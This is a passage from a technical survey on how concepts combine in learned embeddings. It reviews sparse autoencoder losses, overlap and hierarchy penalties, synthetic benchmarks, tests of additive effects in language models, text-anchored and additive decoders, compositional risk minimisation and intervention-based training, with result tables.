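| Labelled averages | 3.162 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| CCE | 3.163 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Principal components | 3.684 | 0.580 | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| K-means | 3.474 | 0.728 | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Dictionary learning | 3.367 | 0.745 | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
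| Random | 4.925 | 0.059 | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

On CLEVR, CCE's vectors are almost identical to the labelled averages. Ordinary k-means mostly found combinations instead of colours. Its best vector for each colour had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.77 (0.5 is chance), but its best vector for each of the nine combinations reached at least 0.87.

The results are weaker for the bird photographs in CUB and the true and false statements in Truth. CCE's vectors were again the closest to the labelled averages, with cosines of 0.770 and 0.804. But the mismatch between reconstruction and prediction noted earlier for the birds also appeared for the statements, and on both datasets CCE predicted combinations no better than k-means. The labelled averages predicted them much better, so the embeddings contained information that CCE didn't extract.

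Uneven data may be part of the reason. When Stein and colleagues removed some red objects from the balanced CLEVR subset, CCE's vector for red moved away from the labelled average.

Even the CLEVR score is less stable than the table suggests. In the paper's comparisons of CCE variants, the full method scores 3.41 on CLEVR, with a standard deviation of 0.18, while its cosine stays at 0.99. Those comparisons do support the second term of the objective, since the cosine falls to 0.78 without it.

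Stein and colleagues also used CCE on full datasets, whose true concepts are unknown. In the bird photographs, it found one vector for white birds and another for birds in people's hands, and the sum of the two vectors picked out white birds in people's hands. Other sums lost a concept. For example, GPT-4o, which named each concept from its top 20 pictures, labeled the sum of "wrens" and "birds with food in their beaks" as just "wrens".

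Classifiers trained on CCE's concepts were slightly more accurate than those trained on the other methods' concepts for birds (76.5% against 75.8% for the next best), skin lesions and true statements. For news articles they came third, at 61.7% against 62.2%. CCE took 7,947 seconds to extract concepts from the news articles, compared with about three seconds for principal component analysis.

### What a sparse autoencoder's loss rewards

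CCE needs the number of attributes in advance, but nobody can list the attributes that a language model represents. Sparse autoencoders avoid the question by learning one long list of vectors with no grouping. Given an activation h from some layer of the model, the autoencoder computes

f = φ(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = W_d f + b_d,

and its loss is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λR(f).

Each entry of f is called a latent, and the matching column of W_d is its dictionary vector. The function φ sets most latents to zero. R(f) is a sparsity penalty, traditionally the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' absolute values. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

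The reconstruction ĥ is a sum of dictionary vectors regardless of how the activations are arranged. In the tetrahedron example, a dictionary with one vector per combination reconstructs every object perfectly but has no vector for red.

The sparsity penalty favours a dictionary with one latent per combination, even for the square. With unit vectors for red, blue, cube and sphere, a red cube needs two latents of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. With a unit vector for each combination, it needs a single latent of 1.41. A limit on the number of active latents also favours combinations. The limited size of the dictionary favours separate concepts, however, because there are far more combinations than concepts. A larger dictionary therefore makes it easier to learn combinations instead of concepts.

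*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for general and specific concepts. Suppose an activation contains "dog" with strength 3 and, at right angles to it, whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs, with strength 4. The L1 penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 with a separate latent for each part, but √(3² + 4²) = 5 with a single latent for the whole corgi. The general "dog" latent therefore tends to stop responding to corgis, a fault called absorption. In a related fault, splitting, the dictionary has no latent for a general concept such as mathematics, only separate ones for algebra, geometry and so on.

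Both faults harm composition because a concept's vector no longer appears in every combination that contains the concept. The usual remedies add a term to the loss or change how the autoencoder reconstructs the activation. A Matryoshka autoencoder, for example, reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small initial part of the dictionary and then with larger and larger parts. This favors general concepts in the early part, because its few vectors have to account for every activation.

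### Penalties on overlap between dictionary vectors

Another remedy is to penalise dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, minimise

‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖ + λ Σ_{i<j} (d_i · d_j)²,

where d_i is the dictionary vector of latent i. Their aim is to let people change one concept without disturbing others. If one reads each latent from an activation by taking the dot product with its dictionary vector, raising latent j by δ also changes the reading of latent i by δ(d_i · d_j). Miller and colleagues prove that the average error in the model's output after such a change has an upper bound that grows with the average squared dot product.

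The penalty can never reach zero, because a dictionary has many more vectors than the activation has dimensions (about 28 times as many in the experiments). With unit vectors at that ratio, the squared dot products between one vector and all the others sum to at least 27 on average. Random vectors give about 28, which is already close to this minimum. The penalty can push apart vectors that overlap more than random ones would, such as near-duplicates, but a low value is not evidence that the dictionary's vectors represent meaningful concepts.

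The figure of 27 also makes the upper bound weak. The squared distance between two probability distributions is at most 2, so the bound is informative only for small changes or for outputs that depend weakly on the latents.

Miller and colleagues inserted their autoencoder halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, so that all information had to pass through it. They fine-tuned the autoencoder, froze its dictionary and then adapted the language model to it, so the concepts belong to a modified model. Overlap fell as λ rose, and accuracy on a benchmark of school mathematics problems didn't change significantly.

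They then swapped latents that represent first names. In one example, replacing the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" changed the subject of a word problem to Aquaman, and the model still gave the right answer, 624. Across 12 names and 3,960 problems, they found that the penalty made such changes more isolated. Names are an easy case, though, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

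Jin and colleagues combine overlap with activity. For each latent i they find the latent j whose dictionary vector is most similar, with cosine ρ, and add

ρ² · (‖f_i‖ + ‖f_j‖)

to the loss, averaged over all latents. Negative cosines count as zero. Here ‖f_i‖ is the length of the list of latent i's values over a whole batch of inputs, so the term depends on how the two latents share the work across inputs. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in each of 100 inputs. One latent that covers them all has a length of √100 = 10. Two latents that cover 50 each add up to 2√50, or 14.1, although the L1 penalty is 100 in both cases. The new term therefore discourages splitting, which the L1 penalty ignores here.

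Its effect on absorption is more limited. Let α be the share of the general concept that the specific latent has taken over, A the sum of squares of the general concept over inputs without the specific one, and B the sum of squares of what is peculiar to the specific concept. With ρ held fixed, the term is smallest at

α = 1 / (1 + √(A/B)),

not at zero. Jin and colleagues report a median A/B of about 82 in their trained autoencoders, which puts the minimum at about 10% absorption. They treat this as close enough to zero, and it is certainly better than the full absorption that L1 favours.

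The next table shows averages over five training runs on Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents, about 100 of them active at a time. Absorption is measured with concepts such as "starts with S", and the last column shows how well the language model's predictions are preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Autoencoder | Absorption | Cosine with most similar vector | Predictions preserved |
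|---|---|---|---|
| No structural term | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| Overlap penalty (OrtSAE) | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| Cross-sample consistency | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

The consistency term cut absorption by about two thirds without harming the predictions. However, its advantage over a plain overlap penalty is within the reported error, and the Matryoshka autoencoder had the least absorption, with slightly worse predictions.

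Finding the most similar vector among 65,536 takes a lot of computation. Jin and colleagues limit the overhead to roughly 10% by searching within random blocks of 8,192 and applying the term only every fifth step. They also warn that the term may suppress distinct concepts whose vectors are moderately similar. In the parallelogram, red and cube have a cosine of 0.8, so the term would treat them as candidates for merging.

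### A hierarchy of concepts

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the relation between general and specific concepts into the extractor. Each general latent, such as "dog", has its own small autoencoder that runs only when that latent is active. The small autoencoder adds at most one specific vector, such as the difference between a corgi and an average dog. The specific concepts under one general concept are therefore mutually exclusive, much like the values of an attribute.

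Their loss also contains a bi-orthogonality penalty on the general latents,

‖ED − diag(ED)‖_F / (m² − m),

where the rows of E are the directions along which the encoder reads the m latents and the columns of D are the dictionary vectors. An off-diagonal entry of ED measures how much adding one latent's vector changes the reading of another. The penalty thus allows two dictionary vectors to overlap as long as the encoder can read them separately.

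As mentioned earlier, the best colour and shape classifiers for the parallelogram each ignore the other attribute. An encoder that uses their weights would have a bi-orthogonality penalty of zero, but an overlap penalty would be 0.64 and would push the dictionary away from the correct vectors. Bi-orthogonality is therefore the better match for embeddings that are additive but not orthogonal. (It too can only hold approximately when there are more latents than dimensions.)

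Muchane and colleagues trained the extractor on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. With little extra computation, it reconstructed them better than a flat autoencoder with the same number of general latents, and it had less absorption. Its strongest latents for the same text in different languages also overlapped more. Of the eight strongest latents at the end of an English passage and the eight at the end of its French translation, an average of 8.4 appeared in only one list, compared with 9.8 for the flat autoencoder.

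This seems to result from the architecture. Muchane and colleagues included the penalty to encourage compositionality, but they didn't know how to measure compositionality and were unsure whether the penalty had helped. When they removed it in a smaller test on the model's word vectors, the concepts looked no worse. They kept it because it reduced the number of latents that never become active. Whitening the word vectors beforehand mattered much more, since without it the concepts made no obvious sense.

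A hierarchy doesn't encourage reusing concepts across combinations either. An extractor could have general latents for cube and sphere, with a separate vector for red under each. This would reconstruct the tetrahedron just as well as the square, with the same number of active latents. The two vectors for red would be equal if the embeddings were additive, but no term in the loss rewards making them equal.

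Labels would help, because a concept loss like the one in a bottleneck model could require one latent to be active for every red object. Each latent has only one dictionary vector, so every red object would receive the same direction for red, though not necessarily in the same amount. Other latents could still hold corrections for particular combinations, so the labels wouldn't guarantee that the activations themselves are additive. Labels would also bring back the need to list the concepts in advance.

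### Synthetic activations with known concepts

Absorption tests cover only a few concepts, and benchmark scores for autoencoders vary a lot between training runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore generate artificial activations whose concepts they know exactly. They draw 16,384 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, reduce the overlap between them and compute each activation as

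a = Σ_i c_i d_i + b,

where c_i is the strength of concept i and b is a constant. On average, 34 concepts are present at a time. Some are much more common than others, and there are weak correlations between them. Two thirds of the concepts belong to 128 family trees, in which a specific concept can appear only with its general one and siblings exclude each other.

This test is easy in one respect, because every activation is constructed as a sum of concept vectors. An autoencoder that can't recover the concepts here is unlikely to recover them from a language model's activations.

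Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents. They used fewer latents than concepts because this is probably also the case for real models. They matched dictionary vectors to true concept vectors and checked whether each latent was active when its best-matching concept was present. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both measures but were poor at reconstruction, and none of the five types was perfect.

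Matching pursuit autoencoders had the opposite result. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each chosen vector's contribution before choosing the next. Their reconstruction was better, but their dictionary vectors were further from the true concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the method exploits small accidental overlaps between the concept vectors. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an extractor has found the right concepts, as the scores for bird photographs already suggested.

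The benchmark doesn't include interaction terms, so it can't show whether an extractor would report an interaction as a concept, which CCE can do on the tetrahedron. It also doesn't remove particular combinations from training. Both would be easy to add to this kind of generator and would test composition more directly.

### Do the effects of concepts add up?

People often use dictionary vectors to change a model's behaviour, for instance by removing one concept and strengthening another. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tests whether the effects of such changes on language models add up as the vectors do.

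For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer. They kept the contributions of a random subset S of these latents, removed those of the rest and left everything else in the activation unchanged. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded a single number g(S), such as a measure of the model's preference for one pronoun over another. Their SAE Additivity Residual is

SAR₁ = min over θ of E[(g(S) − θ₀ − Σ_{i∈S} θ_i)²] / Var g(S).

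SAR₁ is the share of the variance in behaviour that no sum of the latents' separate effects can explain, or 1 − R² for the additive fit. In the terms used for embeddings, each latent is an attribute with the values "present" and "absent". SAR₂ is the share that remains unexplained after adding a term for every pair of latents. With 16 latents there are 65,536 subsets, so a behaviour that varied at random across them would have a SAR₁ of almost exactly 1.

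A linear decoder makes the activation a sum of the latents' contributions, but the later layers are not linear. Suppose two latents each add 1 to the input s of a neuron whose output is max(0, s − 1). Either latent alone has no effect, but together they raise the output to 1. The best additive prediction leaves a third of the variance unexplained, so SAR₁ is 1/3. Effects are guaranteed to add up only if the rest of the computation is linear, up to a constant, over the activations being tested. Miller and colleagues' upper bound relies on a similar assumption, that the scores behind the output probabilities depend linearly on the latents.

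Ma and colleagues studied six behaviours in each of three models (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), for a total of 18 settings. As a comparison, they rotated the 16 contributions among themselves to get 16 new vectors with the same span and sum. The learned contributions had a lower SAR₁ than the rotated ones in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the median SAR₁ was 0.022 for the learned contributions and 0.120 for the rotated ones.

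The choice of vectors therefore matters, not just the subspace they span or the layers that follow. But the autoencoder may not have isolated independent concepts. SAR₁ will also be low if a single latent accounts for most of the change in behaviour, because any function of one on-off variable is additive. A random rotation would spread that latent's contribution over many vectors and create interactions between them. Comparing the latents with rotations that preserve the sizes of the individual contributions would help separate these explanations.

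Sums of single effects predicted the behaviour on new subsets with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding pairwise terms raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 settings. Pairwise terms also did better than an equal number of randomly chosen three-way terms, so the improvement didn't come merely from having more parameters.

Effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues added vectors to steer the model than when they removed contributions that were already there. They combined 16 published steering vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the response on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. The vectors' individual effects left 64% of the variance unexplained. Adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

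One likely reason is the size of the change, since a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances but not over long ones. In line with this, when Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution in the earlier experiment, SAR₁ fell in eight of the nine settings they checked. SAR₁ was also usually lower near the end of the network, for both rotated and learned vectors, because less nonlinear computation remained.

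Better reconstruction doesn't seem to make effects more additive. Across six autoencoders trained at the same place in a small Gemma model, a prompt's reconstruction error barely correlated with how often additive predictions got the direction of a change wrong (−0.11 to −0.01 for three behaviours). SAR₁ correlated more strongly with how often the direction was wrong (0.27 to 0.43), though some correlation is inevitable because both measure how badly an additive prediction fits.

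The structural penalties on dictionaries constrain the vectors and latents, but not how later layers process them. Rewarding additive effects directly would require running those layers on many subsets for every training prompt. Ma and colleagues used 384 subsets per prompt just to measure SAR₁ and SAR₂, so training with such an objective would take a lot of compute.

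## Objectives that train on recombined concepts

Checking one new combination takes so little compute that training can do it at every step. If an embedding has a separate part for each attribute and a decoder can turn embeddings into pictures, training can combine the colour part of one picture's embedding with the shape part of another's, decode the mixture and penalise a wrong result. This gives the model feedback on combinations missing from the dataset, which penalties on the geometry of existing embeddings can't provide.

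### Swapping one attribute

With a red cube and a blue sphere, the loop works as follows:

1. Encode both pictures, which gives each one a colour part and a shape part.
2. Replace the red cube's colour part with the blue sphere's.
3. Decode the mixed embedding. The new picture should show a blue cube.
4. Encode the new picture, and penalise it if its colour differs from the sphere's or its shape from the cube's.

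The dataset may contain no blue cube, so step 4 can't compare the new picture with a real one. It could instead compare the re-encoded parts with the parts that went into the decoder, but a model can pass this check without separating colour from shape. The encoder can store everything in the shape part and give every picture the same colour part. Swapping colour parts then changes nothing, so the decoder draws the red cube again, and re-encoding it returns the same parts.

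Another solution uses one part to encode shape and the other to encode whether the object is one of two kinds, a red cube or a blue sphere. Every combination of these parts decodes to a sensible picture and re-encodes correctly, and both solutions allow perfect reconstruction, yet neither part of this one encodes colour on its own. The loss therefore needs an outside definition of "colour", which recent methods take from text.

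### Text anchors

*Language-Informed Visual Concept Learning* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the forerunner of these methods. It uses text but recombines concepts only after training. Each attribute, such as category, colour or material, has its own small encoder, whose output vector fills a gap in a prompt such as "a photo of … with … color". The encoders are trained so that a frozen image generator, given the completed prompt, reproduces the original picture.

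Reconstruction alone left the attributes entangled. The category vector for some red berries, for example, also contained "red", so the berries couldn't be made orange. Lee and colleagues therefore asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, for the colour of each object, and added

Σ_k λ_k ‖e_k − t_k‖²

to the loss, where e_k is the encoder's vector for attribute k and t_k is the text embedding of BLIP-2's answer. Without this term, the CLIP score (the similarity between an edited picture and a caption of the intended result) fell from 0.302 to 0.263 for colour edits. In a comparison with two image-editing methods and a simple text baseline, 20 people ranked their edits highest.

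If e_k matched t_k exactly, every red object would have the same vector for red, much as in the minimal concept bottleneck, and the vector would lose the particular shade. Lee and colleagues kept λ_k at 0.001 or less to preserve such details, but this also allows e_k to contain information about other attributes.

### The compositional anchoring loss

In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Language-Grounded Visual Concept Learning*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this trade-off by checking the recombined picture instead of the vectors. They also replace the fixed list of attributes with one that a vision-language model generates for each picture, with a short description of each value, such as "hair length: short, above ears". A single encoder then produces one vector z_i for each attribute, using the attribute's name as a query.

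During training, the method swaps some of these vectors between pictures that share the attribute. A frozen version of the image generator Stable Diffusion draws the result, and a fixed copy of the encoder turns the drawing back into vectors ẑ_i. The loss is

L_comp = Σ_i d(g(ẑ_i), t_i),

where g is a small network that predicts text embeddings, d is one minus the cosine similarity and t_i is the description that attribute i should now have. For the red cube with the blue sphere's colour, the descriptions are "blue" and "cube". The sum includes the attributes that weren't swapped, so it penalises a colour vector that turns the cube into a ball.

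The full objective also contains the reconstruction loss and a term that trains g on ordinary pictures. The gradient of L_comp reaches the encoder only through the drawing. Jung and colleagues keep g and the re-encoding copy fixed in this step because the drawings can look unlike real pictures, and training on them might corrupt both.

Since g lies between the vectors and the text, two reds can have different vectors as long as g recognises both as red. This seems to matter more than the swapping. The table shows the effect of changing one component at a time, with scores for edited photographs of faces. (BLIP scores are another measure of how well a picture matches a caption.)

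| Version | CLIP score (×100) | BLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 23.88 | 49.58 |
| No swapping loss | 22.89 | 47.47 |
| Vectors matched to text directly, without g | 21.1 | 44.72 |
| CLIP instead of DINOv2 as the vision model | 22.03 | 46.21 |
| Simpler encoder, shared by all attributes | 21.63 | 46.8 |

Removing the swapping loss lowered the CLIP score by one point, while changing the vision model lowered it by almost two. Human judges also preferred the complete method. On faces, its average ranking (scaled from 0 to 1) was 0.636, compared with 0.528 for the best text-based editor and 0.465 for an adapted version of Lee's method. The differences were smaller for dogs and cats.

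The evidence on new combinations is weaker. Jung and colleagues show convincing examples, such as a frog with a panda's fur pattern and a scooter floating on water, but they selected these pictures and did not report a success rate over held-out combinations. The generator had also already been trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so some of its ability to compose may come from that earlier training. The automatic scores measure how well pictures match text, which is close to what the loss optimizes.

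L_comp doesn't require the embeddings to be additive either. In the tetrahedron example, the colour part could contain the first and third coordinates and the shape part the second. The third coordinate of a blue object would then still depend on its shape. If the generator ignores that coordinate, every swap produces the right picture and the loss is zero, although the interaction term is as large as before. The loss constrains how the vectors affect the generator's output, which is what matters for editing, but studying the vectors themselves could still reveal shape information in the colour part.

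The method needs no human labels, but it can only separate attributes that the vision-language model recognises and describes. Some attributes are also incompatible. If a picture of a blonde woman is given the hair length "bald", the descriptions still specify blonde hair, and no picture can match both. The loss penalises the encoder for this mismatch.

### Additive decoders

Restricting the decoder is an alternative to using text. Jung and colleagues discuss an earlier method by Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues that swaps the embeddings of whole objects and compares them with their re-encoded versions. They point out that the method relies on constraints such as an additive decoder, because otherwise one part of the embedding could store everything.

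Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study such decoders without any swapping. An additive decoder draws one picture for each part of the embedding and adds them up:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

A part can have several dimensions, such as the horizontal and vertical position of one ball. Training uses only a reconstruction objective and needs no labels, but the user must choose the number of parts and their dimensions.

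This restriction gets around the earlier impossibility theorem, which relied on a decoder that can undo any mixing of the attributes. A short calculation for two one-dimensional attributes shows how. Let the learned coordinates be s and t, and let v₁(s, t) and v₂(s, t) be the true attributes as functions of them. The learned decoder is additive in s and t, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Since it must draw the same pictures as f₁(v₁) + f₂(v₂), the chain rule gives

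f₁″ · (∂v₁/∂s)(∂v₁/∂t) + f₁′ · ∂²v₁/∂s∂t + f₂″ · (∂v₂/∂s)(∂v₂/∂t) + f₂′ · ∂²v₂/∂s∂t = 0.

Here f₁′, f₁″, f₂′ and f₂″ are pictures with one value per pixel. If none of them is a weighted sum of the others, all four coefficients must be zero. In particular, (∂v₁/∂s)(∂v₁/∂t) = 0, so at each point the first true attribute depends on s or on t but not on both.

The condition on the four pictures requires the decoder to be sufficiently nonlinear. A linear decoder has f₁″ = f₂″ = 0, so any invertible mixing of the coordinates would work equally well. Lachapelle and colleagues also assume that the training values form one connected region and that each part produces a different picture for every value. These assumptions rule out a different assignment of coordinates in different regions. The attributes don't have to be independent.

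The same assumptions guarantee that the decoder draws new combinations correctly. Once it has learned the picture of each ball at every height, up to a constant that cancels in the sum, it can add the pictures for any pair of heights. In one experiment, the training pictures never showed both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could still draw such pictures, but an ordinary decoder couldn't. The next table gives the average match between learned and true attributes over ten training runs (100 is perfect).

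| Pictures of two balls | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights vary, training region | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Heights vary, both balls high (held out) | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Both coordinates vary independently | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Both coordinates vary, with dependence | 78.1 | 99.9 |

The theory allows even narrower training data. Suppose the heights of the two balls never differed by more than a tenth of the picture's height. The training region would still be connected and would include every height for each ball, so the guarantee would cover images with one ball at the top and the other at the bottom. However, the guarantee assumes perfect reconstruction, and in practice small errors could accumulate across the region.

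Additive decoders need objects that don't overlap. When one ball hides part of another, the picture is no longer the sum of two pictures, so the researchers removed such cases from the data in which the balls move in two dimensions. Additive decoders have more trouble with attributes of a single object. Changing red to blue alters different pixels for a cube than for a sphere, so red cube minus blue cube doesn't equal red sphere minus blue sphere. An additive decoder with one part for colour and one for shape therefore can't produce all four pictures.

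Object-centric models, which Montero and colleagues found handle new combinations well, come close to this design. Many draw each object separately and combine the drawings with masks that determine which object each pixel belongs to. Each mask depends on all the objects, so the result isn't strictly additive, and Lachapelle and colleagues therefore offer their theory as only a partial explanation of why these models work.

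One can also encourage additivity with a loss instead of building it into the decoder. An earlier method by Peebles and colleagues penalises the decoder's mixed second derivatives, which measure how much the effect of one coordinate depends on another. The method separated attributes on CLEVR images. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that this penalty is zero exactly when the decoder is additive, which helps explain the result.

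### Other rules for combining

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) starts from a similar failure, in which a model reproduced its training scenes almost perfectly but failed on new pairs of the same sprites (small movable figures). The paper defines a problem as compositional only if the training data contain every component that appears in the test data, a condition it calls compositional support.

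Compositional support isn't enough by itself. A training set with only red cubes and blue spheres includes every concept, but it doesn't determine what a red sphere looks like, even for an additive decoder. Adding any picture to the decoder's picture for "red" and subtracting it from the one for "cube" would change the red sphere but leave the red cubes the same.

The rule for combining parts doesn't have to be addition. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, describe results by Wiedemer and colleagues for decoders of the form

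f(z) = C(ψ₁(z₁), …, ψ_k(z_k)),

where each ψ draws or describes one component and C combines them. C could be the rule that a nearer object hides a farther one, which would allow overlapping objects. The strong assumption is that the learner already knows C. Otherwise a network could learn a rule that is right for the training combinations and wrong for all others. Attributes may therefore interact, but only in a way that someone has specified in advance.

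*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* approaches the problem from inside the network. Because networks tend to mix even perfectly separated inputs again in later layers, it proposes forcing them to render the separate inputs, that is, to turn them into pictures. A blurred dot at position (x, y) illustrates why this could help. If its brightness at pixel (u, v) is

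exp(−[(u − x)² + (v − y)²]/2) = exp(−(u − x)²/2) · exp(−(v − y)²/2),

then the dot is the product of a vertical stripe at x and a horizontal stripe at y. A network that draws the two stripes and multiplies them can put the dot at any combination of positions that each occurred in training. If it computes the pixels from x and y in some other way, it can fit all the training dots and still fail elsewhere.

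Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the theory of additive decoders also covers known transformations like this one. But the logarithm of the dot's brightness is not nonlinear enough. It depends on the position only through ux + vy and x² + y², so it is still a sum of two functions, one for each coordinate, after rotating x and y. An additive decoder could extend the pattern to new positions if given x and y, but it couldn't identify which two directions are x and y.

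### Compositional risk minimisation

Recognising a new combination doesn't require drawing it. Mahajan and colleagues apply the idea of additive parts to probabilities instead of pixels. They assume that the probability of a picture x, given its colour a and shape b, is

p(x | a, b) = exp(−E₁(x, a) − E₂(x, b)) / N(a, b).

The energy E₁ is low when the picture fits the colour, E₂ is low when it fits the shape, and N makes the probabilities sum to 1. Assuming that a picture of a red cube must fit both "red" and "cube" is much weaker than assuming that its pixels are a sum of two pictures.

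If the blue sphere is missing from training, the formula still determines its pictures:

log p(x | blue sphere) = log p(x | blue cube) + log p(x | red sphere) − log p(x | red cube) + constant.

In principle, one could learn the three probabilities on the right and combine them, but computing N requires summing the exponentials of the energies over all possible pictures, which is usually intractable. Mahajan and colleagues therefore train a classifier in three steps.

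The first step is ordinary softmax training on the combinations that are present, with the score

−E₁(x, a) − E₂(x, b) + log p(a, b) − B(a, b).

By Bayes' rule, this is the right form for the classifier, where p(a, b) is the frequency of each combination and the learned number B(a, b) replaces log N(a, b).

Training can't learn B for missing combinations, so the second step calculates it from the training pictures:

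B*(a, b) = log of the average over x of [exp(−E₁(x, a) − E₂(x, b)) / S(x)],

where S(x) is the sum of the exponentials of the scores of all the training combinations. If the classifier has learned the true energies, S(x) is the probability p(x) of the picture. Averaging any quantity divided by p(x) over pictures drawn from p gives the sum of that quantity over all pictures, and here that sum is N(a, b). The third step replaces the training frequencies with equal ones, so that the missing combination is no longer impossible.

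The method works on the parallelogram, where the widest-margin classifier failed. Suppose each combination is a round cloud of points with the same spread, centred on its corner. The energies are additive exactly when the centres are. With the red sphere missing, the model predicts its centre at

(1.8, 0.6) + (−1.8, −0.6) − (−0.2, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6),

which is correct. Orthogonality isn't necessary because the classifier models where each combination lies instead of drawing a boundary between the ones it has seen.

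The tetrahedron violates the assumption. With the blue sphere missing, the predicted centre is (−1, −1, −3), but the real centre is (−1, −1, 1). The other three corners are closer to the real centre than the predicted one is, so the model classifies the blue sphere as one of those objects and gives red a higher total probability than blue. In general, an interaction in the data has the same effect.

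Whether the method can generalize to a new combination depends on the combinations in the training set. Each combination can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each concept present. The new list must be a weighted sum of the training lists, with weights that sum to 1. For example, the list for a blue sphere is the list for a blue cube plus the list for a red sphere minus the list for a red cube, so the weights are +1, +1 and −1. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of combinations that meet this condition the discrete affine hull, and they prove that there is no guarantee of generalization outside it.

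For m attributes with d values each, they prove that

2c(md + d log d)

randomly drawn combinations are enough to reach all of them with a probability above 1 − 1/c, if d is large enough. For six attributes with ten values each and c = 10, this comes to about 1,660 of the million combinations. A well-chosen cross of 55 would also be enough.

The experiments used standard datasets with two labelled attributes, such as kind of bird and background in Waterbirds, with one combination at a time removed from training. The table shows each model's accuracy on its worst combination, averaged over the choice of removed combination. The "best alternative" is the best of three methods designed for unbalanced data.

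| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best alternative | CRM with the learned B | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 75.5 | 55.7 | 78.7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 39.0 | 67.8 | 58.9 | 81.8 |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 60.5 | 68.2 | 58.7 | 73.4 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 7.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 58.7 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.9 | 65.7 | 52.4 | 67.9 |
| NICO++ (photographs) | 35.3 | 36.7 | 31.0 | 40.3 |

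(On NICO++, combinations were already missing from the original training set.)

Compositional risk minimisation (CRM) did best on every dataset, although its lead on NICO++ was within the reported error. Using the learned B instead of the calculated one made the results much worse, so the second step is essential. On CelebA, CRM's lead over the next best method grew from 14 to 28.9 percentage points when five attributes were used instead of two. But when no combinations were missing, another method did better on three of the six datasets.

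The objective also gives the model additive structure. The energies come from a linear layer on top of the encoder, so the weight vector for a combination is always the sum of one vector for each concept. Only B, which doesn't depend on the picture, can differ freely between combinations. The drawback is that the method needs labels for every attribute, including the background and others that the user doesn't want to predict.

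### Training with interventions

In *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) instead supervise training with labelled groups of data. One group is ordinary, and there is one more for each concept, produced by intervening on that concept alone. With two concepts, these groups correspond to three corners of the square, and the task is to generate the fourth, in which both concepts have changed.

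They insert a small context module in front of an existing decoder. It turns random noise into one noise variable per concept, ε, and then into concept values

c = Aε,

where the matrix A represents how the concepts influence one another. Another linear layer converts c into the embedding that the decoder expects. Each intervention has its own version of A, which removes the other concepts' influence on the chosen concept and learns new weights for that concept's noise. To change two concepts at once, the user applies both modifications to A. Training never includes this case.

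Markham and colleagues prove that the concept representations and their distribution are identifiable if each concept is a linear function of the embedding plus noise, these functions are linearly independent, and the data include an intervention on every concept. The context module only approximates this model.

The researchers tested composition by comparing generated images with real held-out ones, using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two sets of data are (lower is better). Two of the datasets contain simulated scenes with controllable colour, shape, size and orientation. 3DIdent contains rendered objects, and the interventions changed the object and background colours.

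| Model | Simulated, independent concepts | Simulated, dependent concepts | 3DIdent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context module | 0.081 | 0.127 | 0.051 |
| Context module added to a trained model, then fine-tuned | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.063 |
| Context module, all groups pooled | 0.306 | 0.203 | 0.068 |
| Original model, all groups pooled | 0.248 | 0.212 | 0.056 |

On the simulated scenes, the context module did much better than the alternatives. The version trained on pooled data has the same architecture, so the improvement over it must come from keeping the groups separate. Part of that improvement is expected, though, because a model trained on pooled data has no setting for requesting a particular combination.

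The results were weaker on 3DIdent, where the module was only slightly better than the original model and the fine-tuned version was worse than the original. The module was clearly better for single interventions on this dataset (0.014 against 0.049), so learning each concept separately didn't ensure that two would combine well.

A likely reason is that the module constrains only the layers before the decoder. The embedding is the sum of a separate contribution from each concept, but the decoder can be any nonlinear network and has never received the embedding of a doubly changed picture. If the appearance of one concept depends on another, the objective doesn't determine what the decoder will draw. Montero and colleagues' decoders also failed on combinations they had never received, even with perfectly separated inputs.
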